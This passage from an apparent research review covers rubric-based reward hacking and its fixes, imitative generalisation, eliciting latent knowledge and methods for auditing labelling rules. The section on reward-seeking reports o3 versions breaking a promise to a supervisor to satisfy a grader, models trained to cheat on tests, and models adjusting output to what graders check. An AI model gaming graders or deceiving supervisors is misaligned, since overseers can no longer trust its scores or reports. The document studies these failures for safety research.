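GPT-4o-mini was the verifier during training. Every 20 training steps, a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored the models' responses to separate test questions. The table gives the judge's scores for the largest model, which has 8 billion parameters.

| Test | Training | Best score | Average, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|
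| HealthBench-Hard | Full rubric | 31.2 | 28.2 |
| HealthBench-Hard | About half the criteria dropped | 31.5 | 30.1 |
| ResearchQA (science) | Full rubric | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| ResearchQA (science) | About half the criteria dropped | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropping criteria slowed the decline more than it raised the peak score. Even with half the criteria dropped, the science score fell 16.4 points from its best. A developer who could recognise the peak would get a better result by using the full rubric and stopping there than by dropping criteria and training for longer. However, finding the peak from these scores requires the stronger judge, which costs about 20 times as much as the verifier.

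Rubrics often repeat a requirement in different words, which makes randomly dropping criteria less effective. If three criteria cover the same requirement, dropping each with a probability of 50% removes all three only 12.5% of the time. The researchers therefore also tried dropping similar criteria as a block. In six comparisons, this raised the stronger judge's late scores by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points.

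The 2.8-point gain is doubtful. It comes from the only setting in which the researchers ran each method twice, and they compared the later runs, where blocks scored 25.9 and separate dropping scored 23.1. In the earlier runs, separate dropping did better, by 26.2 to 25.1. Its two scores differ by about three points, so most of the gains in the study could be due to chance, though probably not the seven-point gain in science.

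Dropping 60% of the criteria in a fixed rubric gave slightly worse scores late in training than dropping none. Giving more weight to the criteria that best separate the current responses also gave slightly worse scores than dropping none, perhaps because the model is often learning to exploit those criteria. Random selection also can't add criteria that are missing from the rubric.

### Repairing rubrics before training

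Yang, Zhang and colleagues look for missing criteria before training begins. In their method, RubricArmor, a language model tests each rubric by writing a response that meets every criterion but is seriously flawed. If the verifier gives the response full marks and a separate judge confirms the flaw, another model revises the rubric. The program accepts the revision only if the flawed response now fails at least one criterion and a reviewing model finds the valid criteria intact. The program repeats this process for up to seven rounds.

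The researchers tested the rubrics on nine sets of response pairs in which the better response was known. Rubrics that a model wrote directly from the question identified the better response 70.1% of the time, compared with 77.1% for the repaired rubrics and 74.0% for the best competing method. The repaired rubrics were hardly longer, so most of the improvement came from rewording or replacing criteria. When the attacking model only described possible flaws instead of writing out flawed responses, accuracy fell to 71.7%, which suggests that even a model has trouble finding the gaps in a rubric just by reading it.

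Training on the repaired rubrics also produced better models in most tests. On AlpacaEval, where a judge compares a model's answers with those of a reference model, a 7-billion-parameter model won 28.9% of comparisons before training, 30.2% after training on the unrepaired rubrics and 33.6% after training on the repaired ones, adjusted for length. However, the researchers did not track a stronger judge's scores during training, so the results are only indirect evidence that the repairs reduce reward hacking. The method also relies on a language model to confirm each flaw, and that model's mistakes can end up in the rubric.

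### Revising rubrics during training

Rezaei and colleagues revise rubrics during training based on the model's responses, whereas anyone attacking a rubric before training has to guess what the model will learn to exploit. They start with rubrics written by people. At each step, a language model compares eight pairs of responses to a prompt, with one response in each pair from the model in training and the other from an earlier version. It lists differences that the rubric does not cover and turns them into new criteria, about eight per prompt. Some of these address faults directly, such as one that requires the response to avoid "over-specification and over-enumeration".

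On AlpacaEval, training on the human rubrics alone raised the model's win rate from 30.0% to 46.4%. After adjusting for length, the win rate barely changed, going from 28.2% to 28.0%. Most of the apparent improvement therefore came with longer answers, as Mahmoud and colleagues also found with machine-written rubrics. Adding criteria during training raised the unadjusted win rate to 55.0%, but the adjusted rate only to 30.4%.

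This remedy adds criteria that no person has approved. The 1,500 general prompts had about 15,500 human-written criteria in total. The program would add about 36,000 more if it wrote eight new criteria per prompt on each of three passes through the data.

Fan and Yoon stay closer to the original rubric. Their method rewords criteria between stages of training, and accepts a new wording only if it brings the verifier's judgments closer to those of a panel of stronger judges and a reviewing model confirms that the requirement hasn't changed. It also gives more weight to the kinds of criteria the model fails most often. To stop verifiers from crediting absent content, the method gives each criterion three scores and uses the lowest. The scores measure whether the response satisfies the criterion, whether it contains the required content, and whether it has evidence to support it.

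A 4-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 13.0% for accuracy on HealthBench-Hard, compared with 10.6% after ordinary training and 8.8% before any training. In an ablation, keeping the criteria's wording and weights fixed lowered the score by 3.2 points, and removing the evidence checks lowered it by 1.2. By the end, the program had revised 45% of the criteria for the HealthBench training questions.

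When Fan and Yoon took the final rubric and trained a new model on it from the start, accuracy reached only 9.0%. If this result holds up, a person could approve an excellent finished rubric and still get little benefit from it, because the revisions helped by responding to a particular model's mistakes as they arose. But Fan and Yoon ran each experiment once, and it is odd that training on the improved rubric did worse than ordinary training on the initial one.

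### Adding criteria for faults

The most obvious way to fix a rubric that puts 90% of its weight on what an answer includes is to add criteria that penalise faults. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest this as a next step but have not tried it. Their results on HealthBench, whose rubrics give 22.5% of their weight to faults, are sometimes encouraging. Judges with and without the rubrics chose the same model on 58.5% of prompts, compared with 27.8% for the machine-written rubrics. But the questions also differed, and the researchers used the HealthBench rubrics to test the model, not to train it.

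In experiments by Rezaei and colleagues, adding a fixed list of general requirements to the human rubrics raised the length-adjusted AlpacaEval score from 28.0% to 30.3%, about as much as adding the new criteria did, but lowered the unadjusted score by two points. A person could approve a few general requirements much more easily than thousands of new criteria.

Penalties for faults are harder to write and apply than rewards for including required facts. An expert can list the facts that a good answer needs, but an answer can be misleading or bloated in too many ways to list. A catch-all criterion such as "contains no medically incorrect statements" covers many of them, but the verifier has to check every claim in the answer, which is much harder than finding one required fact. Heavy penalties could also train a model to say very little.

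### Models that learn to please their grader

Better rubrics change what a model is rewarded for, but the model may still learn to pursue the reward itself. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. The grader can be any process that scores the model's output, such as a verifier with a rubric. If the grader is accurate, a reward-seeking model does what its developers want, so its scores look like those of a model that shares their aims.

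To tell the two apart, the researchers changed what models believed. They trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos, in which the grader favours one behaviour and the company's leadership favours the opposite. They trained a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. The documents had to cover both parties, because a model that learned only the grader's preference might assume that everyone else shared it. The measure is

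gap = rate of a behaviour when the grader favours it and leadership opposes it − rate when leadership favours it and the grader opposes it

They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a reinforcement learning run without safety training. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, but needs the tool to complete its task. The table shows how often the model broke the promise.

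| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

On average across 14 tests, later versions also sided more with the grader on coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. This happened whether the grader's preference conflicted with leadership, users or a fictional EU law. When the documents described a conflict between two of those three instead, the results changed much less over training, so later versions had not simply become more responsive to everything in the documents.

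The increase was clearer in some tests than in others, and the late version's 87% was close to its rate before it read any documents. There, the documents mainly led it to keep its promise once it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. Højmark and colleagues also did not compare kinds of grader, so rubrics may encourage reward-seeking more or less than software tests do. But the behaviour is not confined to o3. They cite Anthropic's report that early training versions of Claude Opus 4.8 speculated about what a grader would check and adjusted their output to match.

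A model that learns to exploit a lenient grader may also become more inclined to follow graders in general. Other researchers had trained a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b to cheat on tests for reward. On one choice of coding style, its average gap in the grader's favour was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model. Kimi K2.5's gap rose from 2 points to 15 after similar training.

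Improving the approved rules might not remove this tendency. A reward-seeking model that correctly predicts what the new rules reward will score well on them, so training has nothing to correct. The model might then follow the rules only while it believes a verifier is applying them.

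## Judging hypotheses when nobody can check the answers

The remedies for reward hacking mostly relied on a judge who could recognise a better answer, such as an expert or a stronger model. Some questions have no such judge. For example, nobody can check today a model's forecast of a policy's effects over the next ten years. But people could still judge the general claims behind the forecast, such as how fast an infection spreads or how often similar policies have failed.

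Paul Christiano's *Learning the prior* (2020) proposed a training method based on judgements of this kind. Beth Barnes, who worked on the idea with him at OpenAI, explained a simplified version in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)*. The rule that people judge is a body of statements about the world, called z, which could be a few pages of notes or a whole library. The label for a hard case is the answer a person would give if they assumed z was true. Barnes calls the scheme "more of a research proposal than an algorithm".

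### Letting people do the generalising

Christiano starts with a set of questions with known answers, D, and a set with unknown answers, D*. D might contain forecasting questions from the past few years, and D* questions about the coming years. The usual approach is to train a neural network on D and run it on D*. Many patterns fit D equally well, and the network's answers on D* depend on which of them it tends to learn. This tendency acts as the network's prior, meaning the probability assigned to each hypothesis before any data is taken into account. Nobody chose this prior; it is a by-product of the network's design and training.

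Barnes is particularly concerned that a model may learn to give the answer a person would give, even where it has better information, because developers can train it only on questions that people can answer. Interviewed on AXRP (2021), a podcast about risks from AI, Barnes adds that mistakes in the training labels make this worse. A model that predicts how its trainers will score it can reproduce their mistakes and so score higher than an honest one.

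If D were small, a person could read all of it and answer the questions in D*. If D* were too large for that, the person could answer a random sample, and a network could learn to predict their answers to the rest. The person would do the harder work of applying what they learned from D to D*, and the network would only have to handle more questions of the same kind as the sample. But D may contain billions of examples, so in Christiano's scheme a computer searches for a text, z, that teaches a person what they would have learned from reading D.

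### The objective and the training steps

The search looks for the z that maximises

log P(z) + Σ log P(y | x, z)

where the sum runs over every question x in D with its known answer y.

- P(z) is the person's prior for z, or how probable they think it is before seeing D.
- P(y | x, z) is the probability that the person gives to the known answer if they assume that z is true.

By Bayes' rule, a hypothesis's probability after seeing the data is proportional to its prior times the probability it gives to the data. Adding the logarithms of these two probabilities is equivalent to multiplying them, so the chosen text, z*, is the one the person would find most probable if they could take all of D into account, even though they only have to think about one question at a time.

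A text can also express uncertainty, for example by giving a range for how many people each infected person infects. Barnes says z is therefore not meant to be a single best guess about the world. *Notes on Learning the Prior*, a critical 2022 review, says it is hard to see how the published descriptions could produce anything else.

People couldn't supply all these probabilities themselves, so networks learn to imitate them. In Barnes's version, training has four steps:

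1. People judge how plausible various texts are, and how likely various answers are if a given text is true. They compare two texts or two answers at a time, because absolute probabilities are hard to estimate. One network learns to predict their judgements of texts, and another their judgements of answers.
2. A program uses these networks to search for the text with the highest total.
3. As the search reaches new kinds of text, people judge some of those too, and the networks train on the new judgements.
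4. People read z* and answer a random sample of the questions in D*. A third network learns to predict their answers and labels the rest.

The known answers affect only the choice of z. Christiano stresses that the network answering the questions is trained to match people's judgements and never to predict the truth directly.

### Huskies on snow

Barnes illustrates the scheme with photographs of dogs. The people labelling them know what dogs are but can't tell the breeds apart and have no guide to consult. They do have a set of correctly labelled photographs, in which every husky happens to be standing on snow. In the new photographs, some huskies are on grass.

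Here z is a set of instructions for labelling. Two rules fit the labelled photographs equally well: "a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf" and "if the ground is white, the dog is a husky." An ordinary network may learn the second rule and mislabel huskies on grass, much as the "saint" rule would mislabel professors at Saint Louis University. But people who have never heard of huskies would find the first rule more plausible, because they expect a breed's name to depend on the dog, not the ground.

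To illustrate how the objective uses this judgement, suppose there are 100 labelled photographs, 20 of them of huskies. A person given either of the two rules above assigns each correct label a probability of 95%. A third rule, which describes huskies as small dogs with short legs, lowers that probability to 5% for the 20 huskies.

| Rule for huskies | Prior | Log prior | Fit to the labels | Total |
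|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large, fluffy and wolf-like | 1 in 100 | −4.6 | −5.1 | −9.7 |
| White ground | 1 in 100,000 | −11.5 | −5.1 | −16.6 |
| Small, with short legs | 1 in 100 | −4.6 | −64.0 | −68.6 |

The labelled photographs rule out the short-legged description, and the person's prior rules out the white-ground description. Using the chosen rule, a person can correctly label a husky on grass even if they have never seen one.

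The example works partly because the two leading rules fit equally well. Snow is easier to recognise than a resemblance to a wolf, so the wolf-like description might give each correct label a probability of only 90%. It would then still rank above the snow rule with 100 photographs, but below it with 200. The prior counts only once, while the fit adds up over every example, so a small advantage in fit will outweigh any fixed prior if D is large enough.

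A longer z could solve this problem. It might describe the wolf-like dog and add that all the huskies in the labelled photographs were on snow. That text would fit the labels as well as the white-ground rule does, and it would still give the right answer for a husky on grass. The scheme needs texts detailed enough to explain the quirks of the data, but that detail also makes them harder to judge.

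### Why the labels have to come from z

Training a model to explain its answers, and penalising explanations that people find suspicious, would not force the explanations to match the model's reasoning. For example, a network that looks only for white ground could label every training photograph correctly and explain each time that the dog has pointed ears and a thick coat. People would approve both the answers and the explanations, but the network would mislabel the first husky it saw on grass.

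In imitative generalisation, a person has to use z to produce the label. If z describes pointed ears, the person looks for pointed ears, and a description that didn't help would lose points on the labelled photographs. The drawback is that anything useful the network has learned doesn't affect the labels unless z includes it.

### A text too long to judge

In Christiano's simplest version, z is a few pages long, which is probably far too short to hold what a network learns from billions of examples. On the podcast, Barnes gives the example of AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins. Writing out everything it has learned would be extremely inefficient, and people would have no idea what the text meant.

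Christiano originally suggested that models could help people use a z too long to read. In a debate, two models would argue before a human judge about what z implies for a question, quoting only the relevant passages. In iterated amplification, people would split a question into smaller ones and pass them to models trained to answer in the same way. Another network could generate any part of z on request, so the complete text might never exist.

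In the comments on Christiano's post, jon_crescent asked whether the scheme assumes that the data can be reduced to a small core, as records of planetary movements can be reduced to the laws of physics. Christiano replied that it seemed to, since a trained network's parameters are already a compressed version of the data. That would make z about as large as the network, so Christiano worried that finding such a z might be "just a reframing of the original problem". Christiano had also largely given up on a z much bigger than the network, and now expected z to resemble the network's own structure.

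Barnes describes a version of this in which z is a neural network with notes on what its parts do. One note might say that a particular neuron detects dogs' ears. A blind person could then label photographs by reading which detectors were active, whereas a purely written z would have to explain how to find an ear from the brightness of individual pixels. False notes should usually reduce the score. If a note calls a boat detector a pointy-ear detector, people who rely on it will mislabel dogs. A snow detector with the note "husky" would still score well on the training photographs, but people could notice that it takes no input from the detectors for ears, tails or fur.

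This makes the scheme very similar to interpretability research, which tries to work out what a trained network has learned by examining its parts. *Notes on Learning the Prior* suggests that imitative generalisation may turn out to be a form of interpretability. Both approaches face the same difficulty, since nobody knows whether everything a large network has learned can be put in a form that people understand.

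### Claims that can't be scored one at a time

Even if people could read every claim in z, they would still have to judge how likely the claims are to all be true together. Suppose z contains 1,000 claims and a person is 99% sure of each. If the claims are independent, the probability that all of them are true is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004%. If they all restate the same fact, it is 99%. Someone judging each claim separately would give the same answers in both cases.

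Judging them in pairs isn't enough either, as an example adapted from *Notes on Learning the Prior* shows. Someone rolls a four-sided die and makes three claims about the result:

| | Claim A | Claim B | Claim C | Each claim | Each pair | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First version | 1 or 2 | 1 or 3 | 1 or 4 | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| Second version | 1 or 2 | 1 or 3 | 2 or 3 | 50% | 25% | 0% |

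Each claim and each pair of claims has the same probability in both versions, but in the second version the three claims cannot all be true. A dishonest debater could present the pairs as evidence that the whole set is plausible. With a larger set, someone who checks three or four claims at a time can miss a contradiction in the same way.

One hope was that each claim in z would depend on only a few others, so that people could judge small groups separately. Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, gave a reason to doubt this in a 2022 post that the review discusses. Networks that generate text can often move in small steps between unrelated sentences, for instance from a comparison of huskies and wolves to "Ripe tomatoes are usually red". Each sentence along the way is closely related to its neighbours, so there is no clear point at which to divide them into groups.

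Christiano suggests that people could compare two versions of z instead of assigning a probability to each. This is easier when the versions differ in one statement, but the problem remains. In the die example, adding claim C to the other two changes nothing in the first version and makes the set impossible in the second, so the person still has to consider all three claims together. Irving and Rohin Shah, another safety researcher, agreed that the next step was to understand when judgements of small groups of claims fail. Developers might then prevent misleading arguments of this kind, or show that each has a simple rebuttal.

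### People who predict worse than the network

A person with a good z might still give worse answers than a network trained directly on D, and Christiano acknowledges that the simplest version wouldn't even match a person who had spent years practising on D. Similarly, Barnes says people probably learn to recognise dogs more easily from examples than from written descriptions. Finding a good z is also harder than training a network, because training relies on calculating how each small change to the parameters would affect the score, and there is no equally direct way to improve a long text. Barnes suggests having people demonstrate improvements to z and training a model to imitate them.

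A developer who gets worse answers from the safer method may not use it. But the search could also remove that disadvantage by finding a z that defeats the method's purpose. On the podcast, Barnes describes a z that tells people to copy the output of a big neural network. It would do very well on D, but nobody would know whether to trust it on D*. People would have to give this z a prior low enough for a more informative one to beat it. The husky figures show that this prior has to be lower as D grows, unless the informative z fits the data about as well.

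People's priors may also be poor. People who judged keywords sometimes rejected accurate ones because they didn't know how writers used them, and scientists run experiments because plausible claims are often false. Defenders of the scheme can reply that the data still count, and that people who trust a network's prior more than their own can adopt it. But this works only if people know when their own judgement is worse, and they often don't.

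### Texts written to persuade

The search looks for the z with the highest total from networks that predict people's judgements, which isn't necessarily the most plausible z. It can therefore exploit errors in those predictions, just as a model can exploit a lenient verifier. Having people judge new texts as the search proceeds should correct some of these errors, but it can't correct people's own errors, such as believing a false claim because it is well written.

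Charlie Steiner, commenting on Christiano's post, suggested that a large z might contain patterns that convey information to the network without meaning anything to a person. Christiano replied that z's only function is to help a person answer questions, and that the network only predicts what the person would say. This should discourage hidden messages to the network, but it doesn't protect the person from persuasion. In a later comment that received no reply, Chantiel asked how a dangerous prior could be used to learn a safe one. If the system doing the search had harmful aims, it would have a reason to make z look as safe as possible to anyone inspecting it.

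The network that labels the remaining questions could also fail. Daniel Kokotajlo asked about a network that learns from N human answers, then answers 10N more questions, with a 1/(10N) chance of giving a catastrophic answer each time. It would have about a 90% chance of giving no catastrophic answers in training and a 63% chance of giving at least one afterwards. Christiano agreed that the scheme controls only average quality and that preventing rare failures needs other methods. He still thought it would be progress, because without it developers couldn't tell whether the model's behaviour on hard questions was good even on average.

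### Eliciting latent knowledge

In late 2021, Christiano and colleagues at the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, described a closely related problem called eliciting latent knowledge, which is how to get a model to report what it knows when people can't check the report. In their main example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the security camera will record. If a thief takes the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the camera, the recording looks normal. The system may have predicted the theft, but people who see only the recording would train it to report that the diamond is safe.

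Imitative generalisation was one of the strategies they considered. The computer would search for a z that helps people predict the recordings, in the hope that people who understood the vault as well as the system does would also know whether the diamond was there. But the best z for predicting recordings may not use human concepts, a problem researchers call an ontology mismatch. It might describe the vault only as particles, for example, and people could use it to predict every recording without being able to tell which particles were the diamond.

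Developers could include questions about the diamond in D, so that z would have to help people answer those too. But training would require correct answers, which developers have only for cases where people can already tell what happened. They would also have to think of every important question in advance.

In a comment on *Notes on Learning the Prior*, Irving sees two ways such a scheme could still be safe. The first is if people's judgements of small groups of claims capture nearly everything the model knows, so that a safety margin can cover the rest. The second is if researchers solve a problem like eliciting latent knowledge, then restrict the model to acting on knowledge that people can interpret. In the second case, imitative generalisation can't replace a solution to that problem.

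### Experiments on related methods

There is very little experimental evidence on the scheme. On the podcast in 2021, Barnes said the researchers did not have "anything in mind here that actually seems like it would work". In June 2026, a commenter on the LessWrong forum called imitative generalisation promising but underspecified, and knew of no empirical work on it.

Some experiments have tested parts of this approach separately. *Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language* (2023) is about learning a human prior. Its program represents each possible concept as a sentence, translates the sentence into Python code, and calculates how well it fits a few examples. The researchers then adjust the prior over sentences so that the program's judgements match people's. People never see the sentences, so the experiment doesn't show whether they could recognise a good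 hypothesis by reading it.

*On the Role of Model Prior in Real-World Inductive Reasoning* (2024) searches for hypotheses by giving language models labelled examples and having them propose sentences, each of which should be enough to classify any new example. Inverse Constitutional AI also selects among the hypotheses, but it has no term for how plausible a person finds them. Such a term could make it discard principles that fit the data. In the test on reversed choices, most people would presumably have rejected the extracted principles, because those principles favoured the worse response.

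The most similar method may be the one Biddulph and colleagues (2026) describe in *Prompt optimization makes misalignment legible*. Reinforcement learning stores what a model learns in its parameters, where people can't read it. The researchers instead kept the model fixed and improved its written instructions. One language model attempted the tasks, and another used the attempts and their rewards to propose better instructions. The program kept the best ones and repeated the process. The instructions correspond to z, and their reward corresponds to how well z fits the known answers.

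The researchers used three flawed rewards to see whether the instructions would reveal the flaws. One used multiple-choice questions, half with a hint that pointed to a wrong answer, and rewarded the model for following the hint. Another rewarded agreement with implausible beliefs, but only when the user's history suggested they trusted AI advice. In that test, one set of instructions told the model to check the user's history and debunk or confirm the belief accordingly.

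When the instructions led to frequent reward hacking, the instructions themselves described the hacking in a large majority of cases. Models that hacked as often after reinforcement learning mentioned it less consistently in their written reasoning. The researchers then had a language model delete the parts of the instructions about hacking, which generally reduced the hacking while keeping useful advice. This editing partly substitutes for a human prior, and a person could probably do it, since each run produces only one set of instructions.

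The experiment also supports several of the objections. In two of the three tests, no instructions earned as much reward as reinforcement learning, which suggests that some of what a model learns is hard to put into words. Editing sometimes removed the main description of the cheating but left wording that indirectly encouraged it. The instructions may also fail to mention cheating that the model already does without them. In an early version of the third test, the model was supposed to criticise its own work but often didn't, even before the instructions changed, so the researchers reworded the task. A person who approved a z might likewise miss a bad habit that the model applying it already had.

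## Checking approved rules against individual cases

People who can judge at least some individual cases can use them to test the rules they have approved. Judging rules and judging cases can each catch errors that the other misses. Someone who reads the rule "contains 'saint', so physician" can see that it has little to do with medicine, although the biographies it came from would support it. Someone who reads a few reviews containing "redeeming" will learn that critics mostly use the word to complain, which is hard to guess from the word alone. However, judging cases takes up some of the time that judging rules was mainly meant to save.

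### What 60 cases can establish

Suppose an approved rule covers 10% of 100,000 documents and has an accuracy of 95%. It produces 10,000 labels, of which about 500 are wrong. A developer who doesn't know the accuracy can draw 60 of those labels at random and have a person check them. If the rule were wrong 5% of the time, the chance that all 60 would be right is

0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.046

So if the person finds no errors, the developer can be about 95% confident that the error rate is below 5%. For other sample sizes with no errors, dividing 3 by the number of cases gives the approximate limit. For example, if 300 cases contain no errors, the limit is about 1%.

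This test is strict, since a rule that is wrong only 1% of the time would still fail it 45% of the time. Allowing one error would fail fewer good rules but require a sample of 93 to support the same 5% limit. The person's own mistakes also count against the rule. People mislabelled about 9% of film reviews in the study by Boecking and colleagues, and at that rate a perfect rule would appear to make about five mistakes in 60. Someone therefore has to recheck each apparent error.

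Auditing 200 keyword rules separately, at 60 verdicts each, would take 12,000 verdicts. At the mean speed for film reviews, that is 81 hours of work, compared with the 20 minutes it took to approve the rules. However, if each rule covers 10% of the collection, a random sample of 600 documents will include about 60 that any given rule labels, so the same 600 verdicts can test all 200 rules. Rules for rare keywords need a larger sample. The rule for "unwatchable", which covers 0.8% of the collection, would need 7,500 documents.

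*Weak Supervision for Improved Precision in Search Systems* (2025) uses a shared sample of this kind to estimate how reliable each rule is, instead of inferring it from how often the rules agree. According to the paper, this requires hundreds to thousands of labelled examples. Developers could also use just 60 cases to audit only the combined labels, but one bad rule among 200 would hardly affect the audit's result.

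### Errors that a random sample misses

Suppose 100 of a rule's 10,000 labels are on posts from a skateboarding forum, where "sick" is praise, and the rule gets all 100 wrong. A random sample of 60 labels has a 55% chance of including none of these posts. If it includes one, the developer sees one error in 60 and may reasonably accept the rule. To find 60 of the forum's posts by random sampling, someone would have to read about 6,000 documents. Developers who already suspect the forum can sample its posts directly, but a random audit gives them little reason to suspect it.

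People can find such errors by checking documents where two rules disagree, even if no one has first identified the group of documents the errors fall in. Suppose a second rule, which is right 80% of the time, labels the same documents, and the two rules err independently. The first rule is then wrong on 17% of the documents where they disagree and 1.3% of those where they agree. Sixty disagreements would include about ten of the first rule's errors, compared with three in a random sample of sixty documents.

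A sample of disagreements can't show the overall error rate because it is chosen to contain more errors than usual, so developers also need a random sample. Sampling disagreements also misses mistakes that the rules share. If the rules for "sick", "insane" and "filthy" all wrongly vote negative on some of the forum's posts, the rules agree and those posts are left out of the sample. Documents on which every rule abstains are also worth reading because they show what the rules leave out, such as posts that express distress in words missing from a list.

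### Choosing which cases people see

Hsieh and colleagues compared ways of choosing cases, though they used the cases to inspire new rules instead of auditing old ones. In each round, their program, Nemo, shows a person one example. The person decides on its label and clicks a word that supports it, which creates a keyword rule. The program picks the example with the highest expected value:

value of showing an example = Σ P(person writes the rule) × usefulness of the rule

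The sum covers the rules that the example's words could produce, and the program is built on the assumption that people favour words that predict the label well. A rule is useful if it labels many examples that are still in doubt, either because no rule labels them yet or because existing rules give them conflicting labels. Each such example raises the rule's usefulness if the rule's label matches the classifier's current prediction, and lowers it otherwise.

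The table averages the published scores for each way of choosing examples. The scores are accuracy in percent, except those for a set of spam text messages, which are F1.

| Example shown next | All six datasets | Without the text messages |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 66.0 | 69.6 |
| Where the rules abstain most | 69.6 | 71.2 |
| Where the rules disagree most | 69.2 | 72.0 |
| Highest expected value | 74.3 | 75.4 |

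Showing people conflicts or gaps helped only a little on most datasets. Predicting which rule a person would write helped more, but when the program assumed that people choose words at random, it did no better than a program that showed random examples.

Nemo also restricts each rule to examples similar to the one that inspired it. With both features, Hsieh and colleagues report an average gain of 20% over Snorkel, which shows people random examples. The average calculated from the published scores is closer to 18%, or about 12% without the text messages, where the gain was 47%.

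Those tests used simulated users. In a study with 15 people on Amazon reviews, Nemo's average accuracy over 30 rounds was 74.7%, compared with 66.7% for random examples and 59.7% for the method by Boecking and colleagues, in which people only approve proposed rules. But the methods were compared over the same number of rounds, not the same amount of time, and approving a rule took about half as long as writing one. Boecking and colleagues also asked 200 questions, so 30 may be too few for their program to learn what people approve.

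Nemo can miss errors because it uses the classifier's predictions in place of the truth. If the classifier wrongly treats the skateboarders' posts as complaints, a rule that would correct the mistake counts as harmful, so Nemo is less likely to show anyone the post that would inspire that rule.

*DALL* applies the rules, then has people review selected cases. It offers three lists: the 10% of cases where a trained classifier's two highest-scoring labels are closest, the 10% where the rules conflict most, and all those that no rule labels. A language model suggests a label for each case, with reasons, and proposes new phrases and rules. The reviewer can then correct the label or change the rule.

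In a test on news articles, three groups of six people worked with rules alone, with rules and the lists, or with the full system, which added help from the language model. Accuracy levelled off for people who had only rules. It was higher with the lists and highest with the model's help, which also saved time. The groups were small, and the test doesn't show which list helped most. The model's suggestions may also influence people's verdicts, as they did in the experiment by Schroeder and colleagues, which would make the review a less independent check.

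### Repairing a rule with labelled cases

Li and colleagues use labelled cases to rewrite rules automatically. One of their rules labels a product review positive if it contains "star" or "stars", so it gives the wrong label to a review that begins "one star. rather poorly written". Their program, RuleCleaner, adds a condition that makes the label negative if the review also contains "one".

The program first finds the fewest votes it can change on the labelled cases so that each case has enough votes, enough of those votes are right, and each rule is right often enough. It then finds words that separate the cases a rule should label differently and adds them to the rule as conditions. Changing as few votes as possible, and leaving some wrong votes alone, helps to keep the rules from fitting a small sample too closely. This can still happen, since the new rule would mislabel "five stars,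 one of the best".

With at most 150 labelled cases, the repairs raised accuracy on eight of nine datasets when Snorkel combined the votes. The gain depended heavily on how the votes were combined, as tests with four other methods showed.

| Method of combining votes | Accuracy before repair | Accuracy after repair |
|---|---|---|
| MeTaL | 53.8% | 69.3% |
| Dawid–Skene | 56.6% | 67.2% |
| FlyingSquid (the three-rule method) | 61.9% | 68.8% |
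| Majority vote | 68.5% | 69.0% |

Majority vote was already about as accurate before the repairs as the other methods were afterwards. A developer using majority vote would have gained half a percentage point of accuracy from the labelled cases.

The repairs also took more human work than giving 150 verdicts, because the researchers chose cases so that the combined rules were right on half and wrong on half. If the rules are right 80% of the time, someone would have to label about 375 random cases to find 75 errors. The language model GPT-4o labelled the examples directly for a total of $254 and was more accurate than the repaired rules on six of seven datasets.

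Repaired rules are also harder for a person to approve. The original "star" rule has three parts, one condition and two outcomes. With 40 labelled cases, the average repaired rule for news articles had 28 parts. Someone who approved the original would have to read the new version as a small program, which a rater with no programming experience might not be able to do.

### Keeping rubrics that reproduce a known preference

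For rubrics, developers can automate the check if they already know which of two responses people preferred. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *OpenRubrics*, had a language model write a rubric for each prompt after seeing ranked responses. The same model then used the rubric to compare the responses in pairs, and the program kept the rubric only if

pairs on which the model picks the preferred response / all pairs ≥ 0.5

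It also dropped any individual pair that the model got wrong. Many prompts have only one pair, so their rubrics pass or fail on a single case.

A single case is a weak test. Suppose that half the rubrics leave the model at 50% accuracy and half raise it to 75%, which is close to what Kawabata and Sugawara found for good rubrics. The filter passes 50% of the first group and 75% of the second, so good rubrics make up 60% of those that remain. Requiring at least four right answers on five independent pairs would raise that share to 77%. The real filter may do worse than this, because the model was shown which response people preferred when it wrote the rubric. The rubric could pass by describing that response. Testing it on a pair the model hadn't been shown would give better evidence.

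*CDRRM* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar filter after a more careful analysis of how the two responses differ. A judge's average accuracy on three tests was 85.8% with rubrics written this way, 79.0% with rubrics written in one step, and 76.4% with no rubric. Neither paper compares filtered rubrics with unfiltered ones, so it is unclear how much the filters contribute.

A rubric can also pass even if some of its criteria are useless. When Liu, Yang and colleagues removed one to three criteria at random from each rubric in existing training data and retrained the judge, its accuracy changed by less than half a percentage point. Other filters therefore test each criterion separately. *Prosa* (2026), a test of chatbots in Brazilian Portuguese, applied its criteria to responses from 16 models. It dropped criteria that every model passed, that every model failed, or that the two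 best models failed while the worst passed. It also dropped criteria on which the verifier's verdict changed when it was run again. Together, these filters removed 34.9% of 12,920 criteria.

In *Rubricon*, Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026) filter criteria without using human preferences. They drop a criterion if a weaker model's responses meet it noticeably more often than a stronger model's do. Their full method produced rankings closer to those from expert rubrics than any competing method did, but they still recommend that experts review every rubric.

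These filters can remove criteria that people would want to keep. If stronger models tend to write longer answers, a criterion against padding will look like a mistake. If all 16 models make the same factual error, the criterion that catches it will look impossible to meet. A safety requirement that every model meets today is useless for ranking them, but it could matter a lot once a model trains against the rubric.

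### Cases that a filter can't cover

A preference filter can check a rubric only on cases that already have preference labels, and these tend to be easy. For example, the existing datasets that *RubricBench* draws on contain mostly pairs with an obvious winner. Some pairs in *OpenRubrics* are easier still, because they match the highest-rated response to a prompt with the lowest-rated one. A rubric that separates the best from the worst may not help choose between two good answers, which is the choice that matters late in training.

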